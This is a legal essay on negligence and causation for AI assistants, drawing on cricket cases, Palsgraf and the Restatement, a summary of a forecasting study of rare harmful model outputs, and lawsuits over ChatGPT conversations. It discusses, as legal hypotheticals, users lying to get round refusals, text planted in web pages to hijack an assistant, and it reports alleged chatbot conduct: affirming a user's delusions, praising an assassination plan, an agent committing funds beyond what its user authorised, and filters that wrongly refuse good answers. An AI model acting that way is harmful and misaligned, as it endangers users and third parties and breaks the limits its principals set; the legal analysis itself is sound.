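Foreseeing a risk does not always oblige someone to guard against it. The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Bolton v Stone* (1951). In August 1947 a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground in Manchester, and it struck Miss Stone outside her house, almost 100 yards away. The top of the fence was about 17 feet above the pitch, and players had hit balls into the road about six times in roughly three decades. The cricket club knew that another ball could land there. It still won the case, because the chance of a ball hitting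 anyone was so small that a reasonable person would have taken no precautions.

In *Wagon Mound (No 2)*, the plaintiffs owned two ships that were damaged when oil spilled from the *Wagon Mound* caught fire. The trial judge rejected their negligence claim because he found that the ship's officers would have regarded a fire as possible only in very exceptional circumstances, so it was not reasonably foreseeable. The Privy Council disagreed, holding that a real risk can be foreseeable even if it is remote, and that a reasonable person ignores a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The ship's engineer had no such reason, since spilling the oil was an offence and wasted money, and a vigilant engineer would have noticed the leak early and stopped it.

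The judgment also explains why the two lawsuits over one fire produced different findings. The plaintiff in the first case owned the wharf, and its own manager had let the welding resume. If it had proved that the ship's engineers should have foreseen a fire, the defendants could have replied that the manager should have foreseen it too, and at that time a plaintiff's own carelessness was a complete defence in New South Wales. The shipowners who sued in the second case did not have this problem. A finding about what a defendant "ought to have known" therefore depends partly on what the plaintiff can prove without defeating its own claim. If a developer wins one case over a failure on a strange input, a later plaintiff might still win a case over the same failure.

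Developers would like courts to treat them like the cricket club in Bolton v Stone. Like cricket, a general-purpose assistant is lawful and useful, and nobody can make it perfectly safe. A developer might add that a failure in one answer out of 10 million is a far smaller risk than any the House of Lords considered.

The risk in Bolton v Stone should be compared with the number of people an assistant will injure across all its conversations, not with its failure rate per answer. According to the Privy Council, a mathematician could have worked out that an accident like Miss Stone's was likely only once in several thousand years, and that figure covers all the cricket played on the ground rather than a single hit. If an assistant answers 2 billion relevant questions a year, one failure in 10 million is 200 failures a year.

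Later cricket cases support counting this way. In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), which the High Court quoted in *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020), balls repeatedly landed in gardens beside a ground. Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane thought the club was negligent each time a ball came over and did damage, partly because it was certain to happen again. A developer with 200 expected failures a year looks more like that club than the one in *Bolton*.

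In *Lewis*, a cricket ball hit a woman in the eye as she walked through Battersea Park in London. The trial judge awarded her almost £17,000 because the council had put up no warning signs, and remarked that the number of matches did not really matter. On appeal, Mr Justice Stewart held that it did. The park's cricket pitches had 317 bookings in 2014, the park received at least 10 million visits a year, and a parks officer employed since 1989 knew of no similar injury. The trial judge should have considered this clean record, although it did not decide the case, and the council won. A developer could likewise offer evidence that its assistant had answered billions of questions with few reported injuries, although injured users may never discover or report that an assistant was the cause.

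Two other points in *Lewis* favour the user with asthma. Mr Justice Stewart thought a sign unnecessary because anyone on the path could see adults playing cricket. A user can't see an assistant's mistakes in the same way, because a dangerous answer may look exactly like a safe one. The council also relied on section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, which lets an English court consider whether requiring a precaution would prevent or limit a desirable activity. The judge thought the section irrelevant because the only complaint was a failure to warn. A developer could cite the section against a claim that it should never have released its assistant, but the section would be less useful against a claim that the assistant should have mentioned the fumes.

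### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the developer picks 10,000 cleaning questions at random from the kind users send, and every answer is safe. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when p is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 tests, this gives a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000.

The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million similar questions a day would produce 300 dangerous answers. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million tests without a single failure, and a person or program would have to check every answer.

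Random tests are also a poor way to find strange inputs. If one cleaning question in a million combines dialect, old units and symbols, a random sample of 10,000 questions has only about a 1 per cent chance of including one, so the developer could run the test as planned and learn nothing about such messages.

Tests that look for a particular weakness need far fewer questions. If the assistant leaves out its warning on one in 50 cleaning questions written in dialect, a developer that writes 150 such questions has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Writing that many questions costs almost nothing, and given the published results on mixed languages, a developer would find it hard to justify leaving dialect out of the safety tests for a product that the public uses.

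Strange inputs are hard to test thoroughly because oddities combine. Suppose a developer lists 20 kinds, including dialect, old units and symbols, and writes 3,000 questions for each, enough to exclude failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. Testing each kind alone would take 60,000 questions, testing every pair would take 570,000, and testing every set of three would take about 3.4 million. The message in the example combined three oddities, so a developer could test sensibly and never try anything like it.

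Whether the plaintiff can prove constructive knowledge may then depend on which oddities cause the failure. If dialect alone makes warnings less common, ordinary tests in dialect would have exposed the weakness. If the warning disappears only when all three oddities occur together, the plaintiff will struggle to show that reasonable testing would have found it. An expert witness could find out by sending the model many versions of the message, each with one oddity removed, if the developer has kept the same version of the model.

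### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A developer can estimate how common a failure will be before seeing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict rare failures from small tests. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, a leading developer.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that passes one test might still produce dangerous advice one time in 200. The researchers therefore ask each question many times to estimate the proportion of answers that are dangerous, which they call the question's elicitation probability. Much of the risk after release often comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities, and these highest values tend to rise predictably as the number of questions grows.

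The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of each question in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the proportion of questions that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the number of questions expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

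Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 questions produces dangerous advice one time in 22,000, and the worst of 1,000 produces it one time in 150. If p is the probability of dangerous advice, −ln p has fallen from 10 to 5. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst of 10,000 will produce dangerous advice about one time in 12, and the worst of 100,000 almost three times in ten. A developer that asked the original 1,000 questions once each would probably have seen no failures.

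Small probabilities also add up. If users ask a million questions and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For chlorine gas, they looked for the answer that mixing bleach and vinegar produces it. They had a model write 100,000 questions for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared the forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 other questions. The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before post-training.

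Forecasts that used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all sample sizes. The method was too optimistic 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler statistical method was too optimistic 72 per cent of the time. The method's forecasts of what fraction of questions would exceed a chosen danger level were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, compared with a factor of thousands for the simpler method.

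The forecasts for the worst question were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These misses mostly involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. But a company with billions of users has reason to care about the difference between one in a million and one in a billion.

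In a more realistic test, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 10,000 questions at least 100 times each and searched the full answers for a telltale word, such as "bleach". In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst question would elicit the word more than half the time. All these models date from 2024, so the accuracy figures may not hold for newer ones. A developer would also have to make a new forecast for each new model, because its weaknesses may be different.

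A forecast can fail because it depends on only ten scores, which an unusual sample can distort. A small sample may also miss all of the really dangerous questions. The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the size of their test, and forecasting from 1,000 questions to 2 billion would mean going more than six.

The most serious limitation for strange inputs is that the method assumes users will send the same kinds of questions as the testers. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users send different kinds. Even a careful forecast based on standard English could completely miss a weakness in dialect. The requests about chemicals also came from simulated users who wanted harmful instructions, while the user in the example wanted to clean a bathroom. The researchers did get accurate forecasts in a separate experiment without hostile users. That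 experiment measured how different instructions from deployers affected a model's choices, but it used artificial multiple-choice questions.

Suggested methods include taking test questions from past use or a small trial release, and monitoring the model after its release. After a year, the developer will have much better evidence than it had on the first day, including real messages in dialects and formats that its testers never considered. The developer will then find it harder to claim that it could not have known how people write to its assistant.

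### Comparing a precaution with the injuries it prevents

The formula B < P × L is usually called the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the tugboat decision and set out the formula fifteen years later. A developer can use a forecast to estimate P. Suppose that the assistant answers 2 billion questions a year about household chemicals and gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10 million. One failure in 20 causes an injury, because most users ignore the advice or suffer no harm. The average injury costs $500,000.

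That makes 200 failures and 10 injuries a year, with an expected loss of $5 million. A precaution that prevented every failure would be worth up to $5 million a year. This is only a quarter of a cent for each of the 2 billion answers, but the total would pay for a substantial safety team.

Few precautions prevent every failure, and most of them have side effects. Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year to run and prevents 80 per cent of the injuries, which saves $4 million. It also blocks some perfectly good answers. Those refusals are part of the burden, since users lose help they should have had. If each wrongly refused answer costs a user $1 in time and trouble, whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how often it makes that mistake:

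| Good answers wrongly refused | Refusals a year | Total burden, including $1 million to run the filter | Less than the $4 million saved? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | $1.02 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | $1.2 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 million | $3 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 20 million | $21 million | No |

The filter stops being worthwhile when it wrongly refuses about 1 answer in 670. The dollar value is a guess, and some refusals would do far more harm. For example, someone who has already mixed two products and asks what to do could be injured if the assistant refuses to discuss them.

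The user's lawyer should therefore propose a precaution with fewer side effects. A separate program could check whether an answer tells someone to combine products that react dangerously and, if so, add a warning or send the answer back for correction. The user would still get help with the bathroom. An unnecessary warning takes a few seconds to read, so B is much smaller than it would be for a filter that refuses to answer.

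P is the least certain number in the calculation. If the estimated failure rate could be wrong by a factor of six in either direction, the expected loss is between about $800,000 and $30 million a year. A real release would need a much longer extrapolation, so the error could be greater. But the developer may not need a precise figure. A warning system that costs $200,000 a year and prevents most of the injuries is worth having anywhere in that range, while a $10 million system might not be. In *Wagon Mound (No 2)*, nobody had to calculate the exact chance of a fire because the leak was so easy to stop.

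Under the formula, large companies also have to do more. A small developer with the same failure rate and 2 million relevant questions a year would expect one injury in a hundred years, an average loss of $5,000 a year. It could reasonably decide not to build a $200,000 warning system that a company with a thousand times as many users ought to have. That may seem unfair to the small developer's customers, who face the same risk per question. They would be better off if the small developer could buy a shared safety tool for a few dollars.

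English judges do not use the formula, but they weigh similar factors. The High Court of Justice listed the chance of an accident, its potential seriousness and the measures that could prevent it. English law may be stricter when the risk is large. In *Bolton*, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. On that view, expense can excuse a defendant for ignoring a small risk but not a substantial one, and ten serious injuries a year might well count as substantial.

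Abungu (2026) wants courts to keep examining the facts this closely when they decide breach, so that liability does not extend too far. This matters because the same failure rate can make one precaution obligatory and another unreasonable, as the calculation shows.

### Who can find the failures, and who wants to

Only the developer can do much of this testing. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) that this creates a paradox, because the people best able to foresee harmful behaviour have little incentive to look for it.

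Rane first argues that users should not have to foresee a model's mistakes. People predict what others will do by imagining what they think and want, and they tend to do the same with a machine that writes fluent sentences. But a model does not fail in the ways a person would. Rane mentions a self-driving Uber that hit a pedestrian because its software did not recognise jaywalking, and a version of Claude that stocked an office vending machine with metal cubes. Developers also train models to sound reasonable, which makes the mistakes harder to notice.

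Developers know that models behave unexpectedly. Since each model learns different things from its training, testing is the only way to find out what a particular model will do. When a company keeps a model's code and data private, outsiders cannot test it as thoroughly as the company can. But testing costs money, bad results are embarrassing, and competitors may be releasing products without waiting. Rane concludes that companies often choose not to look for failures, or not to share what they find.

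As a remedy, courts would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that nobody should use AI where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing detailed studies of its model's behaviour, having independent testers try the model on a representative sample of real uses, and letting outsiders verify the data and code. The developer would also need a review before anyone used the model for a new purpose. A court would ask who supplied the test data and whether the developer had removed any unpleasant results.

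The claim about users is convincing and fits the cleaning-products case, since a person who wants to clean a bathroom cannot know that writing in dialect may remove a safety warning. The claim about developers is too strong. Rane writes that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publicly reveal any testing of how their models could go wrong, but Anthropic published a model card for Claude 3 in 2024, and its researchers published the forecasting method described above. Developers do test for failures and publish some of the results, so a better question is whether they test enough, particularly for weaknesses that would be expensive to fix.

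Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about incentives. They argue that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability, and cite research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that such records can also make insurance and finance easier to obtain. But inspectors and insurers have decades of experience with nuclear power stations, and whether the finding holds for AI companies depends on how courts treat the records. A company's lawyers may also care more about avoiding a damaging document than about getting cheaper insurance.

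Constructive knowledge already solves part of the paradox, because a developer gains nothing in law by refusing to test. In practice, though, the plaintiff has to prove what reasonable tests would have shown, and may need expensive experts and access to the model to do it. Many injured people will settle or give up, so developers still have an incentive not to test. Rane's presumptions would help by making the developer produce the evidence.

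The presumption against using AI where people could get hurt goes too far, however. People ask general-purpose assistants about medicines, electrical wiring and bleach every day, so the presumption would apply to almost any assistant the public can use. Many of the assistants' answers to these questions prevent injuries. Requiring a representative sample is also a weak test, because a sample that reflects ordinary use will contain hardly any strange inputs. Independent testers would need to include far more odd messages than users send.

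### Which precaution was missing?

A developer who accepts all the statistics can still reasonably object that every developer knows its assistant will sometimes fail, and that this knowledge doesn't show what it should have done differently. Rane's earlier paper on the reasonable person supports this objection, because it describes breach as neglecting a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken and that would have prevented the harm. Rane now proposes that courts should think of AI behaviour as "foreseeably unforeseeable", but that phrase alone doesn't identify a precaution.

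Forecasting overcomes only part of the objection. It estimates how often an assistant will show a behaviour that the tester has defined in advance, such as telling someone to mix bleach and vinegar, but it doesn't explain which feature of a message causes that behaviour. The developer can still check answers for the behaviour, whatever the cause. Once it knows that its assistant will probably recommend a dangerous mixture 200 times a year, it can no longer say it had no idea what to guard against.

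In the cleaning-products case, what the user must prove depends on which precaution they say the developer should have taken. If the complaint is that the developer did not test the assistant on dialect, the user must show that testing would have revealed the weakness and that the developer would then have fixed it. If the complaint is that nobody monitored the assistant after release, the user must show that similar failures had already happened and that a competent developer would have noticed them in time. At 200 failures a year, there may well have been earlier ones, but finding them among 2 billion answers is difficult without an automatic check.

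A check on the assistant's answers is the easiest precaution to defend, and it would have prevented the injury if it had recognised the dangerous combination. But if the assistant replied in the user's own mixture of dialect and symbols, a check that searched for the usual product names might have missed the combination. The developer would then argue that the check would have failed for the same reason the assistant did, and the user would need an expert to show that a reasonably designed check would have worked.

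The objection is much stronger when nobody had thought of the behaviour. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide suffered an unusual kind of poisoning, and a developer might never have listed that substitution. The developer could still have checked for advice to eat toxic substances, and that broader check might have caught the mistake. But some harms will not fit any category a competent developer would have listed. No one can forecast how often a behaviour will occur without first describing it, and a plaintiff who can point only to the general unpredictability of AI has not shown what the developer should have done.

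## Proximate cause and the acts of other people

Once the plaintiff has identified the precaution the developer should have taken, the court can compare the injury with the danger that precaution was meant to prevent. This comparison is the core of proximate cause, and it becomes harder when someone else, such as a hacker, another company or the user, helped cause the injury.

### Two kinds of cause

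An act can be a factual cause of an injury without being a proximate cause. Suppose the bad cleaning advice sends the user out to buy bleach, and a bus hits them on the way and breaks their leg. The advice is a factual cause of the injury, because without it the user would have stayed at home, but no court would make the developer pay for it.

A claim can also fail on factual cause alone. If the user had already decided to mix the two products after reading a tip on a forum, and would have ignored any warning, the developer's carelessness made no difference. This is common when the complaint is about information, because the same information is often available elsewhere. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects negligence suits over chatbots and violence to depend largely on causation.

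California courts, which are hearing several of those suits, ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Judges there normally tell juries that conduct does not qualify if the same harm would have occurred without it. English courts have more latitude to find causation. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the final version of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement suggests that a court may ask whether a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage, even if nobody can show that the damage would not have happened otherwise. The Legal Statement still warns, the Law Gazette reports, that "liability gaps" may emerge where an autonomous system made the decision and the claimant cannot prove what caused it.

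### *Palsgraf* and the person nobody had in mind

The judges in *Palsgraf* disagreed about more than whether a judge or a jury should consider foreseeability. Helen Palsgraf was standing on a Brooklyn platform in 1924 when two guards helped a man onto a departing train and dislodged his package. It was wrapped in newspaper and looked harmless, but it contained fireworks, which exploded when it fell. The explosion knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, and they hit her. She won at trial, but New York's highest court reversed the verdict by four votes to three.

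Chief Judge Cardozo wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed". The guards may have been careless towards the man with the package, but they had no reason to expect danger to Palsgraf, who was standing so far away. In Cardozo's view, she could not base her claim on a wrong to somebody else.

Judge Andrews thought everyone owes the world at large a duty not to create unreasonable dangers. Anyone hurt as a result may have a claim, and proximate cause determines where liability stops. Andrews admitted that drawing this line was "practical politics" rather than logic. He thought a court should consider how directly the injury followed, how far away it was in time and space, and whether a reasonable person could have foreseen it. Palsgraf was close by and the explosion led directly to her injury, so Andrews would have let her keep the verdict.

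Their disagreement matters when an AI model injures someone other than its user. In the cleaning-products example, both judges could allow a claim by a child in the next room, because anyone who worries about toxic gas should expect it to spread. The fumes might also set off the building's alarm, and a resident nine floors up might fall on the stairs while leaving. Cardozo would probably reject that resident's claim, since the foreseeable danger was to people who might breathe the gas. Andrews might allow it, because the fall happened in the same building a few minutes later.

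### The risk standard

Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts replaces Andrews's list of considerations with the risk standard, which limits liability to harms that result from the dangers that made the conduct wrongful. In the Restatement's illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might have shot someone, but her toe broke because the gun was heavy, so the hunter is not liable for the injury.

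Anybody could have foreseen that a child might drop a heavy object, but the hunter is not liable because that danger was too slight to make handing over the gun careless. The risk standard therefore requires more than foreseeability, although the two tests usually lead to the same result.

In the cleaning-products example, if the developer's fault was having no check on advice about dangerous chemicals, the risk is poisoning, and the user's asthma attack is within it. If the user choked on the fumes, fell and broke a wrist, that injury would probably count too, since people overcome by gas often fall. But if the bottle of bleach slipped and broke the user's toe, the injury would be outside the risk, as in the hunter's case. The bus accident is also outside it, because a check on chemical advice isn't meant to prevent road accidents.

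### When somebody else's act contributes

Courts used to be quick to excuse a careless defendant when someone else then committed a crime. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), gasoline escaped from a railway tank car and exploded when a man lit a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if the man had struck the match carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

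Section 34 of the Restatement instead applies the risk standard even when another person's act or a force of nature also caused the harm. A deliberate crime can still end the defendant's liability, but only if it was not among the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless.

An intervening act therefore cannot excuse a defendant whose fault was failing to guard against it, since the duty to guard against it would otherwise be worthless. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery, and the decorator had to pay for it.

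English judges applied the same reasoning to self-harm in *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999). The police knew that a prisoner might try to kill himself but left open a flap in his cell door, which he used to hang himself. The House of Lords held that his deliberate act did not break the chain of causation, because the police had a duty to protect him from it. It also halved the damages because he shared responsibility for his death.

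Both defendants had already taken on a responsibility, the decorator for the house and the police for their prisoner. The law does not normally require people to protect strangers from criminals, and developers will argue that they are like a shop that sells someone a hammer. Plaintiffs will reply that, unlike a shop, a developer's model can keep advising the user for months, and it writes every answer the user reads. Section 34 does not resolve that argument, because it limits liability for careless conduct but does not create a duty to be careful.

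### Four people who might come between the developer and the injury

#### A user who gets round safeguards

Suppose an AI assistant normally refuses to help people make toxic gas, but a user who wants to hurt a neighbour lies about why they are asking and rephrases the request until the assistant complies. Developers know that people do this, and a safeguard against misuse has to work on people who lie, so the trick alone should not end the developer's responsibility.

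The amount of effort involved matters more. A developer may have been careless if its safeguard fails the first time a user lies to it, but a safeguard that an expert needed three days to defeat may be as good as anyone could reasonably build. In that case there was no breach, and the court never reaches proximate cause. If the person who defeated the safeguard was also the one hurt, most American states would reduce or refuse compensation, depending on that person's share of the fault.

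*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes criminal offences for users who knowingly bypass an AI system's protections. Such offences make sense, but convicting the user would not clear the developer in a civil case, where two defendants can be responsible for the same injury.

#### A third party who plants text

Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise a web page of cleaning tips, and a stranger has hidden an instruction in the page that makes the assistant recommend a dangerous mixture. Developers have known about this kind of attack, called prompt injection, for years. If the developer carelessly let text from web pages control the assistant's advice, the stranger is like the thief in *Stansbie*.

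A check on the assistant's final answer would catch a planted recommendation as well as an accidental one, so it is an attractive precaution for the plaintiff to propose. If the hidden text instead made the assistant send the user's address to a violent former partner, the plaintiff would need to propose a different precaution, such as limits on what the assistant can send to other people.

#### A deployer who removes protections

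Suppose a supermarket builds a meal planner on the developer's model and turns off the chemical check because customers complained about refusals. If the developer let every business turn off the check and never explained what that would do, it was careless partly because a business might do what the supermarket did. The developer has a much better defence if it reserved that option for laboratories and the supermarket lied to get access.

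Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and alter it. If someone then removes the model's protections, the developer cannot restore them. A plaintiff would have to argue that the developer should have made the protections harder to remove or should not have released the weights at all. To make the second argument, the plaintiff would have to account for everyone who benefits from the release.

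If the check would have missed a recipe written in dialect anyway, the supermarket's decision to switch it off did not cause the injury.

#### A user who harms himself or others

The user in the cleaning-products example mixed the chemicals, but only because the assistant told them to. People ask for advice in order to act on it, so it was predictable that the user would follow it. If the user noticed a strong smell and carried on, a jury might reduce the damages.

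Proximate cause is harder to establish when users deliberately harm themselves. American courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that ended the defendant's liability, with exceptions where the defendant had custody of the person or had caused the mental condition that led to the death. Plaintiffs suing over chatbots can try to use the second exception by alleging that the conversations created or worsened a delusion. When the user kills someone else, plaintiffs also have to show that violence towards other people was one of the dangers the developer should have guarded against.

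### The Soelberg suits

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut, and then killed himself. That December, First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in California state court, and Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court there.

Both allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT fed his delusions. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, Lyons alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg he was not crazy, that enemies were trying to assassinate him, and that his mother was trying to kill him. She also alleges that OpenAI knew about the danger to mentally ill users and rushed or ignored its safety procedures before releasing GPT-4o, the model he used. No court has decided whether any of this is true.

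OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because it overlapped with the state one, but Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. According to Courthouse News, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what the defendant knew or should have known, and that the risk of Soelberg hurting himself may differ from the risk of him hurting his mother. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for either death. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the state case has since joined a dozen others against the company. By December 2026 neither case had led to a reported ruling on causation.

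Judge Seeborg's distinction recalls *Palsgraf*, because Adams was not the one talking to ChatGPT. Under the risk standard, the result for her estate may depend on what OpenAI did wrong. Her murder looks like the result of a different risk if OpenAI's fault was failing to direct suicidal users to help. But if the fault was releasing a model that would agree with a user's delusions of persecution, an attack on the supposed persecutor is one of the most obvious dangers.

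Developers also had a warning from the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, which Krook describes. In 2021, Chail told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin and planned to kill the Queen, and the chatbot called the plan "very wise". He was caught on royal grounds with a crossbow, and in 2023 the sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. OpenAI released GPT-4o the following year. A competent developer of conversational AI would have known about the case, although a single case involving another company's product does not prove that OpenAI should have expected a murder.

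### The Florida State University suits

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI and the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in May 2026.

In her *Complaint* (2026), Joshi alleges that Ikner had hundreds of chats with ChatGPT over several months, about his loneliness, suicide, extremist politics and earlier school shootings. She alleges that ChatGPT identified guns in his photographs, explained how to operate them, and told him how many deaths usually attract national coverage and when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack, it allegedly described how the country would react to a shooting at the university. Joshi argues that anyone who read these chats together would have recognised an imminent threat, and that OpenAI should have built a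 system that alerted a human reviewer.

Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors also say ChatGPT advised Ikner on the place, time and weapon. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) quotes a company spokesman as saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers widely available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal.

OpenAI argues in its motion to dismiss that it could not have known what the gunman planned. According to Law360, OpenAI also denies having any duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. The argument about knowledge is strong if OpenAI means that no employee knew about Ikner. But Joshi alleges that OpenAI should have had a system that would have found out, so the court would need to decide what a reasonable system would have noticed.

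Reason argues that the questions need not have raised alarm, because most people who contemplate suicide never shoot anyone, and a student who fears school shootings might well ask what would happen in one. An example with invented numbers supports this. Suppose 100 of a billion users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 innocent users. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,100 for each attacker it caught. Reviewers could read that many conversations, but the police could not investigate them all. A detector that considered months of chats together might do much better than one that judged each message separately, and Joshi alleges that ChatGPT could remember earlier conversations.

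Factual cause may be a bigger obstacle, and it varies with the allegation. According to Joshi, the gunman's shotgun failed to fire and he switched to a handgun, so instructions for the shotgun are unlikely to have caused her husband's death. The answer about the student union is a more plausible cause, since it named weekday lunchtimes and the attack began at about 11:57 a.m. on a Thursday. But a student might have known that already. The claim that ChatGPT encouraged him does not depend on whether the facts were available elsewhere, though it is hard to prove what made someone act.

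For her claim about the missing alert, Joshi has to show that a reviewer would have read the conversation and called the police in time. She alleges that Ikner arrived at a campus car park at about 11:00. There may have been less than an hour to stop him if only the final messages revealed the danger, but OpenAI had much longer if the earlier chats were enough.

In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that duty depends on whether the defendant created a general zone of risk, while proximate cause concerns the specific injury. That test for duty helps Joshi, although OpenAI can still argue that it had no duty to control a criminal. OpenAI's argument that it didn't know about this particular plan fits better under proximate cause, which the jury usually decides.

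OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defense. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers Joshi's response, and no ruling on the motion had been reported by December 2026. Other plaintiffs have since sued. Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, reports that a survivor filed a separate federal suit in August. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and wrote a plan for murdering him.

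### Do independent bad actors break the chain in England?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Statement is more favourable to developers. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* summarises it as a firm rule that misuse by independent bad actors breaks the chain of causation, so the developer is not liable. The law firm Slaughter and May gives a more qualified account, in which liability for a bad actor's misuse is unlikely unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the defendant should have prevented the misuse.

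English precedent supports the general rule. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals broke into an empty cinema and started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owners were not liable, because they did not know about earlier attempts to start fires there and had no reason to expect a fire. The rule can also be defended on moral grounds, because someone who freely decides to commit a crime is more to blame than a company whose product they used, and a developer with a billion users cannot supervise them all.

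In response, almost every claimant will invoke the exception for misuse that the defendant should have prevented, citing *Stansbie* and *Reeves*. Developers write rules against misuse, train their models to refuse harmful requests and test whether people can get round those refusals. These precautions prove that developers foresaw the risk of misuse, but they should not by themselves prove a legal duty to prevent it. Otherwise, a company could improve its legal position by ignoring misuse.

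Because of the exception, English law is closer to section 34 than the firm version of the rule suggests. A bad actor's misuse should break the chain of causation if the developer took reasonable precautions, or if nobody would have expected that kind of misuse. A developer that left out a cheap and obvious safeguard should not escape liability merely because the person who exploited the omission was malicious.

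Planted text is hard to classify under the Statement because it involves both a bad actor and an AI that may be acting autonomously. Pinsent Masons explains that, under the Statement, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously. If an agent reads a hidden instruction in an email and turns off an elderly person's heating, a court could start from the rule for bad actors or the rule for autonomous systems. The rule for autonomous systems seems to fit better. The attack succeeds only because the agent cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from a stranger's, and the developer is better able than the user to address that weakness.

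### Dividing fault among the developer, deployer and user

Foreseeability helps decide who can be liable, but is much less useful for deciding how much each party should pay. Yao (2026) raises this objection in *Acting with AI* to Lior's proposal that courts describe AI risks in general terms. Yao accepts that a general description can help establish a duty of care, but argues that it does not show how to divide fault between a developer and a user who both contributed to the harm.

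Suppose a jury values the asthma injury at $1 million. The developer never tested inputs in dialect, a deployer turned off the chemical check, and the user ignored a strong smell. All three could have foreseen that someone might breathe toxic gas, so foreseeability alone doesn't determine how to divide the fault. The jury could assign the developer, deployer and user 60, 30 and 10 per cent, or 20, 70 and 10 per cent. The developer's share would be $600,000 under the first division and $200,000 under the second.

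Yao would have courts examine the log of the interaction to find where it departed from what the user had authorised. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the networking but not the sponsorship. Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction and compares each with existing law:

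- When a person uses AI as a simple tool and controls each step, the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- When a person and an AI system plan together, courts can borrow from the rules on independent contractors or professional advice, depending on which of them directs the work.
- When the system changes course without checking with the user, courts can borrow from the rules on employees who abandon their assigned work, and from strict product liability.

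The cleaning-products case fits the rules on professional advice, because the assistant supplied the plan and the user carried it out. Yao classes a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm as a system that changes course on its own.

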